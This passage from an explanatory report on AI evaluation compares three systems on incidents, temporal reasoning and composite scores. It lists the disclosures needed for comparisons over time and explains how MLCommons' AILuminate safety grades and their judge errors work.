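| Incidents per 1,000 | 8 (3.5–15.7) | 1 (0–5.6) | 2 (0.2–7.2) |
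| Serious incidents per 1,000 | 1 (0–5.6) | 1 (0–5.6) | 0 (0–3.7) |
| Temporal reasoning | 70% (66–74) | 72% (68–76) | 85% (82–88) |
| Weakest temporal skill | Deadlines, 10% | Date arithmetic and dated facts, 70% | Deadlines, 40% |
| Users kept a correct answer when the system was wrong | 5% (0–25) | 60% (36–81) | Not measured |
| Mean trust, 1 to 7 (not in the total) | 5.6 (5.4–5.8) | 5.0 (4.8–5.2) | 4.4 (4.2–4.6) |
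| Composite: completion, incidents and temporal reasoning, one-third each | None, failed gate | 0.77 (0.69–0.84) | 0.76 (0.66–0.86) |
| Range of ranks among systems that passed | – | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Fairness, resistance to attack, effect on users' skills | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

The gate uses a one-sided limit, which is why its figures are slightly lower than the upper ends of the intervals for incidents.

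On this evidence I would expect most travel companies to choose B.

 The totals are tied, but C misses 60% of its deadlines, and a fare that expires before the system acts is a lost booking.

### What to fix or disclose for comparisons over time

A later report can be compared with this one only if the conditions stay the same or readers know what changed.

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Versions of the system, tests and judge | A new test or judge can move a score when the system hasn't changed |
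| Prompts | Many agents do worse when a user rephrases the request |
| Tools and time limits | A system that can run code may calculate dates it would otherwise get wrong |
| Effort setting | More reasoning can raise a score, as it did for GPT-5 on Gaia2 |
| Attempts and excluded errors | Dropping failed runs raises the score |
| Cost | A higher score may come only from spending more on each task |
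| Missing scores | Different ways of filling a gap give different totals |

Test versions change quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives version numbers for many of its tests and lists 14 retired tests in a "legacy" section.

Garre and colleagues disclose most of these conditions. They treat each combination of a model and a reasoning setting as a separate entry, run each entry five times per task, and use the same judge throughout. They also disclose a rule that readers could easily miss, which is that attempts running past 60 minutes are excluded. A model that passes two attempts, fails one and times out on two therefore gets 67% for that task. Counting the timeouts as failures would give 40%.

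The best remedy for a missing score is to run the test. If that is impossible, the evaluator can calculate the total twice, using the lowest and highest plausible scores. The two totals will differ by the component's weight times the plausible range. For example, if a component worth 15% could plausibly score from 30 to 60, the total is uncertain by 4.5 points, which is more than the gap between many leading models.

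### AILuminate's grades

AILuminate, from the industry and research consortium MLCommons, reports safety as grades. Its safety benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts per language, half of them private, and covers 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. Each test is a single prompt and answer, and a group of AI models judges whether the answer breaks the rules.

*AILuminate* (2025) explains the grading. The score S is the percentage of answers that break the rules, and most grades depend on the ratio of S to a reference system's score:

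| Grade | Condition | If the reference scores 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | S at most 0.1% | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | Ratio at most 0.5 | At most 1% |
| Good | Ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 | Between 1% and 3% |
| Fair | Ratio from 1.5 to below 3 | From 3% to below 6% |
| Poor | Ratio of 3 or more | 6% or more |

The reference is the worse of the scores of the two safest models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and fairly open weights. Each system gets a grade for each hazard and one overall grade, which is meant for non-technical people making a yes-or-no decision.

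The separate hazard grades are essential because the overall grade pools all the answers and doesn't require a minimum grade for each hazard. Suppose the prompts are spread evenly over the 12 hazards and the reference breaks the rules in 2% of its answers on each. A system that broke the rules in 12% of its answers about self-harm and in none of the others would have an overall rate of 1%, so it would be graded "Very Good" overall but "Poor" for self-harm.

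Judging errors are the largest known source of uncertainty, and a system's error band can span several grades. MLCommons tuned the judges to miss few violations, so they wrongly flag many safe answers. *AILuminate* argues that the reference system has the same bias, which substantially reduces the effect on grades. But false alarms still make systems look more alike, as they did with incidents. If the judges catch every violation and flag 2% of safe answers, a system with a true violation rate of 1% scores 3.0%, and a reference with a true rate of 3% scores 4.9%. The ratio of the system's rate to the reference's rises from 0.33 to 0.60, and the system's grade drops from "Very Good" to "Good". A perfectly safe system would score 2% and could never be graded "Excellent".

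MLCommons is open about what its grades leave out. Its results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, says that the tests have only "negative predictive power", so a good grade means the tests found no critical weakness, not that the model is safe. The page also names three systems that are missing because their providers prohibited testing or asked for the results to be left out. The grades cover ordinary use, and MLCommons has a separate draft benchmark for deliberate attempts to get around a model's safeguards. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, several leading models got "Good" or "Very Good", but every model tested became less safe under such attempts.

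Relative grades also complicate comparisons over time. As small open models get safer, the reference score will fall, and a system that hasn't changed could drop from "Good" to "Fair". Anyone who tracks a system from year to year should record the grade together with the system's raw percentage of violations and the version of the reference.
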